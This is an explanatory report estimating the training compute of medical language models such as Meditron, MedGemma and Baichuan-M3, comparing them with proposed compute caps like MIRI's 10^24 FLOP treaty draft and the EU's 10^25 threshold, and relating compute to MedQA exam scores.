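# How well medical language models perform when trained on less compute than frontier models

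## What compute caps have been proposed, and how are medical language models trained and tested?

Medical language models are AI programs that read and write text for medical purposes, such as answering patients' questions, suggesting diagnoses to doctors and summarising records. Many now also interpret images. Developers usually take a general language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and train it further on medical material, so the resulting model inherits much of the general model's ability. General models have improved in large part because companies have used more and more computation to train them. Several groups that fear the consequences of this trend want governments to set a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. No country has adopted one. A cap would leave medicine with models trained within the limit and, under some drafts, older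 models that exceeded it. How much medicine would lose depends on how far those models fall short of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs each piece of text through billions or trillions of calculations, according to *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a digest by the law firm Cravath, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Using more parameters or more text takes more FLOP, and training on images or audio can raise the total further. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP took ten times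 as much computation as one trained with 10^24.

### Why cap compute, of all things?

Supporters of the strictest proposals want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect that nobody could control it and that it might cause human extinction. They would prefer to ban the dangerous abilities themselves, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then a ban may come too late. They propose capping compute instead because developers can estimate it before training begins.

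The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues for FLOP-based caps in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. According to MIRI, training compute tracks capability reasonably well, outsiders can verify it by monitoring AI chips, and it rises with the money and hardware a developer needs. MIRI also acknowledges that better data and algorithms can make a model trained on less compute outperform one trained on more. Researchers understand the effect of compute early in training fairly well, but they know much less about its effect later in training or when the finished model is answering. A cap on training doesn't limit the compute used to answer, called test-time compute, which allows longer reasoning or several attempts at a question. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on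 the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same objection to the European Union's threshold.

The proposals differ in how they count operations. MIRI's draft counts operations in a 16-bit number format, or the raw total if that is higher, while an earlier treaty draft by Andrea Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, the 32-bit definition would miss most of the arithmetic in modern training, which runs at lower precision.

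Other critics would rely less on compute thresholds. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that developers will game a compute threshold and that regulators will focus on models above it that may be no riskier than those below. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. Experts who answered the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different purposes call for different thresholds, with training compute as one possible metric among several. Much of this debate concerns thresholds that trigger scrutiny, where a badly placed one wastes some effort. Errors are more serious with a ban, which could outlaw a harmless medical model that used too much compute while allowing a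 dangerous one that used little.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and could use only techniques on an approved list. The developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

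Models that already exist would stay legal to use, including those above the line. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Since anyone can download many of them, they saw no feasible way to stop people from running them, but they thought it feasible to stop people from changing them much. The draft therefore bans post-training (training after the initial stage) above 10^23 FLOP, and treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

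Under the draft, the technical body may authorise special terms for "medical technology", as well as for self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These terms could allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto them. A variant of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would instead require a two-thirds vote of the executive council. A separate article restricts AI research but explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

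These clauses allow exceptions but do not guarantee any, and Article IV leaves open whether a general language model adapted for doctors would count as medical technology. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP is still general when the customer is a hospital, and the agreement exists to prevent large general models. It seems safer to assume no exception applies when estimating what medicine would lose.

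In explaining the 10^24 limit, MIRI's staff say they want the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. They concede that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table" and that one set too high would be very dangerous. They add that, unfortunately, "nobody knows" how high is too high.

Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, do not help much here. They relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, which does not translate in any fixed way into abilities such as doing AI research. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving fast. MIRI therefore calls its own cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, is too little to produce superintelligence.

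Given that ignorance, the paper argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It sets the cap a little below the compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. It does not treat those models as dangerous in the relevant sense, but suggests that frontier models may be getting close to some abilities that would be. The lower cap also leaves a margin for progress. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and puts the recent pace higher. It envisages the agreement taking effect one to two years after the time of writing. At a threefold annual gain, a 10^24 model made two years later would match one that had needed 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. The cap would therefore set medicine back less than a comparison of 2025 models suggests, at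 least up to the day it took effect. After that, the limits on algorithm research would slow further gains.

The lower numbers have more practical origins. The draft requires owners to place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips it uses to measure computing power, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these 16 chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which is more than a hobbyist would do by accident, and would need two years to reach 10^24.

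Inspectors may be unable to find clusters that small. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute threshold falls. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. MIRI's staff admit that their 16-chip limit probably cannot be monitored reliably, but chose to give this little weight.

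### Other bans, and thresholds that ban nothing

The 10^24 FLOP figure predates MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a "moratorium threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "danger threshold" at 10^21, above which developers would have to follow safety regulations. This treaty is stricter than MIRI's in a way that matters a great deal to hospitals. It would ban deploying, possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them. The ban would cover existing models, and the treaty's general obligations make no exception for medicine. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved.

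In *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, Miotti describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT and would let a single international institute work above that limit. Miotti acknowledges that too loose a cap could allow dangerous AI and too strict a cap could delay safe work, although the paper's wording swaps "too low" and "too high". Miotti is not very concerned about the delay because the vast majority of AI development at the time used far less than 10^24 FLOP.

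The clearest proposal for a ban near 10^25 FLOP comes from the campaign group PauseAI (2024). It would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. The restriction applies to any system that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, has more than 10^12 parameters, or is expected by its developers to surpass GPT-4. The last two conditions matter because a model trained on well under 10^25 FLOP can now be better than GPT-4 was, and the rule would still cover it. A looser precedent is the 2024 report by the American firm Gladstone AI, which suggested that a regulator could set its highest tier just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. *On the Gladstone Report* quotes Gladstone stressing that these numbers were only illustrations.

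In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a higher cap. He would ban training runs at 10^27 FLOP and only require American companies to register them at 10^25 FLOP.

The best-known threshold at 10^25 FLOP is in the European Union's AI Act, which does not ban models above it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to evaluate the model, report to the authorities and monitor serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

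The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may also rise. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The AI Act is not a good precedent for banning models at 10^25 FLOP.

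A ban would have little effect on a program that only looks for tumours on scans, but it would affect medical language models more because of the way developers make them. Advocates of a ban tend to assume that medicine has little at stake. Miotti lists cancer detection among the applications that are "unconcerned with scaling", and PauseAI exempts image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

### How developers make a medical language model

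In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large body of general text. This stage has traditionally used most of the compute. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Some companies publish their models' parameters so that others can download and adapt them, and medical developers often start with one of these open-weight models.

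Developers may then do continued pretraining, which trains the base model on the same word-prediction task using medical text such as journal articles and clinical guidelines. There is much less of this text than in the original pretraining data, so the extra compute is usually a small fraction of what was used to train the base model.

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, or on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, its attempts are graded, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. In medicine, the grade can come from an exam's answer key or from criteria written by physicians. MIRI's draft uses "post-training" more broadly. Under its definition, pretraining ends where adaptation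 to a task or domain begins, so continued pretraining on medical text would count as post-training and fall under the 10^23 limit.

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill with a small fraction of the teacher's training compute, so its own FLOP count is a poor guide to the computation behind it. Keep the Future Human would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which on a plain reading excludes the teacher's compute. The same medical model could therefore be illegal under a cap that counts the teacher's compute and legal under one that doesn't.

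### How researchers test one

Multiple-choice exams are the oldest and cheapest tests. The model answers questions like those in medical licensing exams, and a computer marks its answers against a key. Diagnostic cases are harder because the model must read a patient's history and findings, often from a published case that puzzled doctors, and name the disease or rank several candidates without a list of options.

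In rubric-graded conversations, the model replies in free text to a patient or clinician. Graders, often other language models, score the reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria usually written by physicians. One criterion might be whether the model told someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. In the last group of tests, which covers images and records, the model interprets X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides, finds facts in a patient's file, or carries out tasks in simulated hospital software, such as ordering a test.

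## Which medical models fit under 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP?

Few developers publish how much compute they used to train a model, but many publish the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text, which others can use to estimate the compute. On these estimates, several open medical models used less than 10^24 FLOP, and the other well-known ones used less than 10^25. Where developers have disclosed enough to tell, nearly all the compute went into the general base model and very little into medical training.

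### The rule, with a worked example

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then uses about two operations per parameter to trace the prediction error back through the model and two more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula leaves out the operations that compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which add a modest amount at the passage lengths used in most pretraining.

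Meditron-70B, a medical model from the Swiss university EPFL, shows how the formula works. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The base model therefore took about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EPFL team then continued pretraining on 48.1 billion tokens, drawn mostly from PubMed, the largest public collection of medical research papers. Their corpus held about 5 million full papers, the abstracts of 16 million more and 46,000 clinical guidelines. This stage added about

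6 × (70 × 10^9) × (48.1 × 10^9) = 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

The total comes to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, of which the medical stage makes up a little over 2%. (The team held back 1.4 billion of the tokens for checking progress, which makes no practical difference.)

Their hardware figures are consistent with this. The cluster processed 40,200 tokens per second, which the team converts to 1.6884 × 10^16 operations per second. That is exactly 6 × 70 billion operations per token, so the team probably used the same formula, and the match is weak evidence. The resulting speed is stronger evidence because it is 42.3% of the theoretical maximum for their 128 Nvidia A100 chips, close to the 45% that others had reported for models of similar size. At that speed, the medical stage would have taken about two weeks.

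Estimates based on hardware can also be wrong. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* lists 588.8 chip-hours for the medical training of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Meditron. Even at full speed, A100 chips could perform only about 6.6 × 10^20 operations in that time, a third of what the formula gives. The published chip-hours are probably too low by a factor of eight, because they assume eight chips while the card's settings divide the work among 64. If 64 chips ran for the stated 73.6 hours, they would need to average a plausible 37% of maximum speed to match the formula. An inspector relying on declared hardware time could easily miss this error.

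For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the formula should count only active parameters, those used to process a given token. AntAngelMed, a Chinese medical model, has 100 billion parameters but uses 6.1 billion for each token, so the formula gives 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Using all 100 billion would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above both caps.

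### The estimates

The table shows estimates from the formula for open medical models and for Llama 3.1 405B, a general model. For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are also general models, it shows MIRI's published estimates. Only the Meditron figures include the medical stage of training, because the other developers have not disclosed enough to estimate theirs.

| Band | Model | Base model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
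|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2.05 trillion | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| | AntAngelMed | Ling-flash-2.0 | 6.1 billion | over 20 trillion | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| | Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.05 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
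| 10^24 to 10^25 | Baichuan-M1-14B | none | 14 billion | 20 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| | Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | up to 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (general) | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | – | 4 × 10^24 |
| | Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | about 35.5 trillion | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| | gpt-oss-120b (general) | none | about 5 billion | undisclosed | 5 × 10^24 |
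| | OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (general) | none | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, is built on the general-purpose Gemma 3 models, and its training figures come from them. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The later MedGemma 1.5 4B keeps the same base and architecture, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). It adds training on three-dimensional scans and whole tissue slides, but this would have to increase the model's total compute tenfold to push it above 10^24 FLOP.

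The other large models in that band are much closer to 10^24 FLOP. A health agency in China's Zhejiang province and two companies, including Ant Healthcare, developed AntAngelMed. Its base model, Ling-flash-2.0, would pass 10^24 FLOP at about 27 trillion training tokens, and the developers disclose only that they used more than 20 trillion. OpenBioLLM-8B, from the American company Saama AI Labs, would pass it at about 21 trillion. Both models probably fit under 10^24 FLOP, but the margins are small enough that a regulator would want the exact token counts.

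Ling-3.0-flash, a newer candidate for a base model, has 124 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. Its training compute would pass 10^24 FLOP only if it was trained on more than about 33 trillion tokens. Its developers have not disclosed the token count, so we can't say with confidence whether it falls under that threshold. If they used 20 trillion again, training would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

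Most models in the middle band come from Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. It trained the first from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Baichuan-M1* (2025). The second is built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, according to *Baichuan-M2* (2025). The third is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. Baichuan credits Qwen3 as its base, and the size matches Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose name indicates 22 billion active parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, then hundreds of billions of tokens in long passages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

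A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out training new models like Baichuan-M2, Baichuan-M3 and the larger versions of MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, while a cap of 10^25 would allow all of them.

### Distance to the frontier

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that the figure was far lower in many cases, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

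The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by McCandlish. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" is consistent with the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also doesn't cover OpenAI or Google.

A developer training right up to a 10^25 FLOP cap would have at least a tenth of the compute used for most of the year's Claude models, and one training up to a 10^24 cap would have at least a hundredth. AntAngelMed's total is less than 1% of 10^26 FLOP. These compute ratios don't measure medical skill. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate MIRI cites, making up a factor of ten would take about two years and a factor of a hundred about four, provided that limits on research did not slow the gains.

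The low frontier figures also give supporters of a cap a reason to tighten it. backslashN called them bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since developers outside the monitored clusters may soon have enough compute to build dangerous systems. If negotiators agreed and lowered the cap to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would exclude AntAngelMed, OpenBioLLM-8B and Meditron-70B, which are now just below 10^24, but not MedGemma 4B or Meditron-7B.

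### How the counting rules could move a model

MIRI acknowledges that researchers still need to settle exactly how to count FLOP, and the question arises even for ordinary pretraining. The software used to train Meditron offers a common technique that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Used in full, it raises the operations per parameter and token from six to about eight. If Meta had trained Llama 2 70B that way, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to produce the same model. That would have exceeded a 10^24 cap on all operations performed, but not a cap that counted only the operations mathematically required to train the model.

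The six-times formula leaves out some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the text it trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. Answers that the developers discard still use two operations per active parameter for each token. Running other models to play the patient or grade the answers adds more compute.

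The Baichuan-M3 Team first trained separate specialist models in questioning patients, giving health advice and general reasoning, then combined their skills in a single model (*Baichuan-M3*, 2026). During training, a simulated patient answered the model's questions, and a language model judged each reply criterion by criterion. Another model split replies into individual factual claims, and a search program checked them against medical sources. One round of training could generate thousands of claims, so the team stored the verdicts for reuse, which cut outside searches by about 85%.

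The team doesn't publish token totals for any of this, but going from 4.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would take about 30 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, at eight operations per active parameter. That is nearly as much text as Alibaba used for all of Qwen3's pretraining. AntAngelMed would need over 5 trillion tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning on that scale seems very unlikely for either model.

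Whether a cap counts training after pretraining may matter more for general models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so MIRI's estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would imply more than 160 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, several times as many as any other model in the table. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI used a lot of compute on later training. If the later training explains the gap, a cap that counted only pretraining might put gpt-oss-120b in the lowest band.

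**Synthetic data.** Generating training text with a language model also uses compute. The Baichuan-M2 team collected over 4 million sample exchanges, with DeepSeek-R1 generating most of the reasoning, and kept 2 million. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had generated the maximum 32,000 tokens for all 4 million, that would have taken about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of Baichuan-M2's training compute. Several failed attempts per sample would raise this figure, but not enough to move the model into a different compute band.

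The balance is different when a large model generates training text for a small one. Generating a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations, while training a 4-billion-parameter model on that token takes 24 billion. A small medical model pretrained largely on text from a large model could therefore be well under a cap if only its own training is counted, but over it if generating the text is included.

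Counting the compute used by teacher models in distillation would change the table most. Google used distillation to train every Gemma 3 model from the beginning. For each token of training text, a larger teacher model estimated the probabilities of possible next tokens, and the student learned to match a sample of 256 of those estimates, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. The teacher therefore had to process all the text too, either during the student's training or in an earlier pass with its estimates stored.

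The teacher performs two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Over the 4 trillion tokens used for Gemma 3 4B, a teacher with more than about 113 billion active parameters would bring total training compute above 10^24 FLOP. The 27-billion-parameter version would exceed 10^25 FLOP with a teacher of more than about 276 billion active parameters. Google says it designed Gemma alongside its frontier Gemini models but does not identify the teacher or its size, so outsiders can't tell whether either model exceeds these thresholds.

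A stricter rule, like the one Keep the Future Human proposes, would also count the compute used to train the teacher. MedGemma 4B would then exceed 10^24 FLOP if its teacher took more than 9 × 10^23 to train, which is quite likely for a large Google model. The 27-billion-parameter version would exceed 10^25 if the teacher took more than 7.7 × 10^24. Baichuan-M2 would stay between 10^24 and 10^25, because adding DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 brings its total to 7.5 × 10^24.

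The stricter rule would be hard to apply to Baichuan-M3. During training, its replies were split into claims by a small model distilled from OpenAI's GPT-5, because GPT-5 itself was too slow. GPT-5 therefore influenced Baichuan-M3's rewards but did not write the answers it learned from. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training compute, but if it exceeded 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP and an inspector counted it, Baichuan-M3 would be over 10^25. Meditron-70B would be unaffected, since its medical corpus consists of published papers, abstracts and guidelines.

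### The separate limit on medical training

MIRI's draft would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and the limit would also cover medical pretraining. This would restrict how much anyone could adapt today's open-weight models after a cap takes effect. The more parameters a model uses per token, the fewer tokens of medical training the limit allows.

| Model | Tokens allowed by 10^23 FLOP | Medical and other later training disclosed |
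|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | 240 billion | 46.7 billion tokens |
| Baichuan-M2 | 520 billion | at most 131 billion in fine-tuning; other stages undisclosed |
| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 620 billion | about 400,000 medical questions; general stages undisclosed |
| Baichuan-M3 | 760 billion | undisclosed |
| AntAngelMed | 2.7 trillion | undisclosed |
| MedGemma 4B | 4.2 trillion | 33 million images with text, among other data |

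Meditron-70B fits easily under the limit. Its medical training stage used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^23 FLOP allowance, though a stage that large would still need permission. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, and at that rate this stage would cost about $20,000.

Baichuan-M2's later training had three stages. The team first adapted the base model to medicine with textbooks, guidelines, drug databases and anonymised patient records, mixed with general and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it twice over on the 2 million samples, and finished with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and probably much less, since few samples would have reached the maximum length. The rest of the allowance would cover roughly 390 billion tokens of the initial adaptation, which the team describe as lightweight, or somewhat fewer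 if reinforcement learning used much of it. The model probably stayed within the allowance, but nobody outside Baichuan can confirm this.

The best evidence of how much compute went into fine-tuning OpenBioLLM-70B is the hardware. Saama AI Labs used eight H100 chips and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. The fine-tuning probably used less than 10^23 operations, because eight chips would need almost five months to reach that total, and a fine-tuning run that long is improbable.

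Google did not pretrain the text-only MedGemma 27B on medical data. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google took about 200,000 questions from existing medical datasets, had a large teacher model write another 200,000, and trained MedGemma on the teacher's answers. Those answers would have had to average about 1.5 million tokens each to use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance in one pass. Google also repeated Gemma 3's general post-training, which would count toward the limit too, but it has not published the size of that training.

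Training on images uses up the compute allowance faster. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma further on about 33 million medical images with text, nearly all of them small patches of tissue slides. This continued pretraining covered the medical data about five times, and medical examples made up a tenth of the mixture. Gemma 3 represents each image as 256 tokens. Assuming about 300 tokens per example including the text, and equal use of every example, this stage took roughly 500 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The same recipe would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP for the 27-billion-parameter model, close to the limit before any reinforcement learning. Google made an image-reading version at that size, but the *MedGemma Technical Report* gives only preliminary results for it. These estimates are rough, and Google may have used the tissue patches less often than their number suggests.

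The limit would most restrict further training of the largest open models that use all their parameters for every token. Further training Llama 3.1 405B on Meditron's 46.7 billion training tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would forbid even though Llama 3.1 itself would remain legal. Doing the same with DeepSeek-R1, which has more parameters in total but uses only 37 billion per token, would take about 10^22 FLOP.

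## How do these models score on medical exam questions, and what does medical training add?

On MedQA, the best-known medical exam benchmark, the strongest models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP now score within about three points of frontier models. The open medical models that clearly used less than 10^24 FLOP are more than 25 points behind, but they are old or very small, and newer models that probably also used less than that score much higher. Most of the improvement since 2023 came from better general base models. Medical training added between 0 and about 14 points, and the largest gains came in large part from training on the same kind of exam question.

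### The four standard tests

MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, a treatment or the mechanism behind a symptom. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and covers 21 subjects. PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a research paper and a yes, no or maybe question about it, so it tests reading more than memory. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, and developers of medical models use the ones closest to medicine, such as anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge.

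| Test | Test questions | Answer options | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4 or 5 | 25% or 20% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 4 | 25% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3 | 33% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,862 in Meditron's selection | 4 | 25% |

Hernández Cano and colleagues give 60% as the human passing score on MedQA. The first three tests come with practice questions, about 10,000 for MedQA and more than 180,000 for MedMCQA, and many developers of medical models train on them. The MedQA scores below are for the easier four-option version, except where the tester doesn't say which version it used.

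### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Meditron-70B scored 70.2% on MedQA in 2023. The EPFL team fine-tuned the model on MedQA's practice questions, had it reason through each test question five times and took the most common answer. Without these steps, and given only five sample questions, it scored 59.8%. A year later, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 78.2% and OpenBioLLM-8B 59.0%, according to Saama AI Labs' *Introducing OpenBioLLM-70B*, which lists GPT-4 at 78.9%.

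Google released MedGemma in 2025. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 64.4% with about an eighth of Meditron-70B's training compute, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% with extra test-time compute, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.1% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93.3%.

In 2026 the smaller model's successor, MedGemma 1.5 4B, scored 69.1%, and Google's frontier model Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1%. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* also lists a retest of MedGemma 27B, which scored 85.3% with new prompts and one attempt per question. The retested model handled images as well as text, so it was probably not the text-only version that had scored 87.7%. The 2.4-point drop is therefore a poor measure of how much the extra test-time compute helped.

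The most recent comparison is in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which averages MedQA scores over ten runs. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, made the medical model KMed-31B from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. KMed-31B scored 94.4%, Baichuan-M3 93.6% and Baichuan-M2 89.3%. Three frontier models of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 96.3% and 96.5%. Newer frontier models have since been released, but they have little room to improve on this test.

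The table lists these results alongside the compute estimates from the previous section. The scores for Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-120b come from Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard. The testers used different prompts and, in Vals AI's case, a different sample of questions, so gaps of a few points between rows may not reflect real differences between the models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | MedQA (%) |
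|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 2025 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 64.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2026 | slightly over 1.0 × 10^23 | 69.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 59.0 |
| Meditron-70B | 2023 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 70.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 87.7 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 90.1 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 2026 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 93.6 |
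| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 91.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (general) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.2 |
| KMed-31B | 2026 | undisclosed | 94.4 |
| o3 (general) | 2025 | undisclosed | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 2025 | undisclosed | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 2026 | undisclosed | 96.4 |

More compute raises scores among models from the same developer and generation. On Vals AI's questions, Llama 3.1 scored 62.6% with 8 billion parameters, 84.8% with 70 billion and 88.2% with 405 billion. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took roughly nine times the compute and added 22 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and added less than four.

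Across model generations, release date predicts scores better than training compute does. Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the table known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, but four newer models scored higher with about an eighth of its compute or less. MedGemma 27B beat OpenBioLLM-70B by more than nine points with about a third of the compute.

KMed-31B probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train too. Google has not said how much text it used to train Gemma 4 31B, but if the model uses all its parameters for every token, it would pass 10^25 FLOP only with more than about 54 trillion training tokens, nearly four times as many as Google used for Gemma 3 27B.

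It is less clear what scores are possible below 10^24 FLOP, because the medical models known to fall under that limit are a poor guide. Qwen3 VL 4B, a small general model from Alibaba, scored 76.8% in Google's 2026 tests, well ahead of both small MedGemmas. Training its language part took about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP if Alibaba used as much text as it did for the other Qwen3 models. NAVER also tested a medical model called L1-30B-A5B, which scored 87.5%. Its name suggests 5 billion active parameters, which would put its training under 10^24 FLOP unless it used more than about 33 trillion tokens of text.

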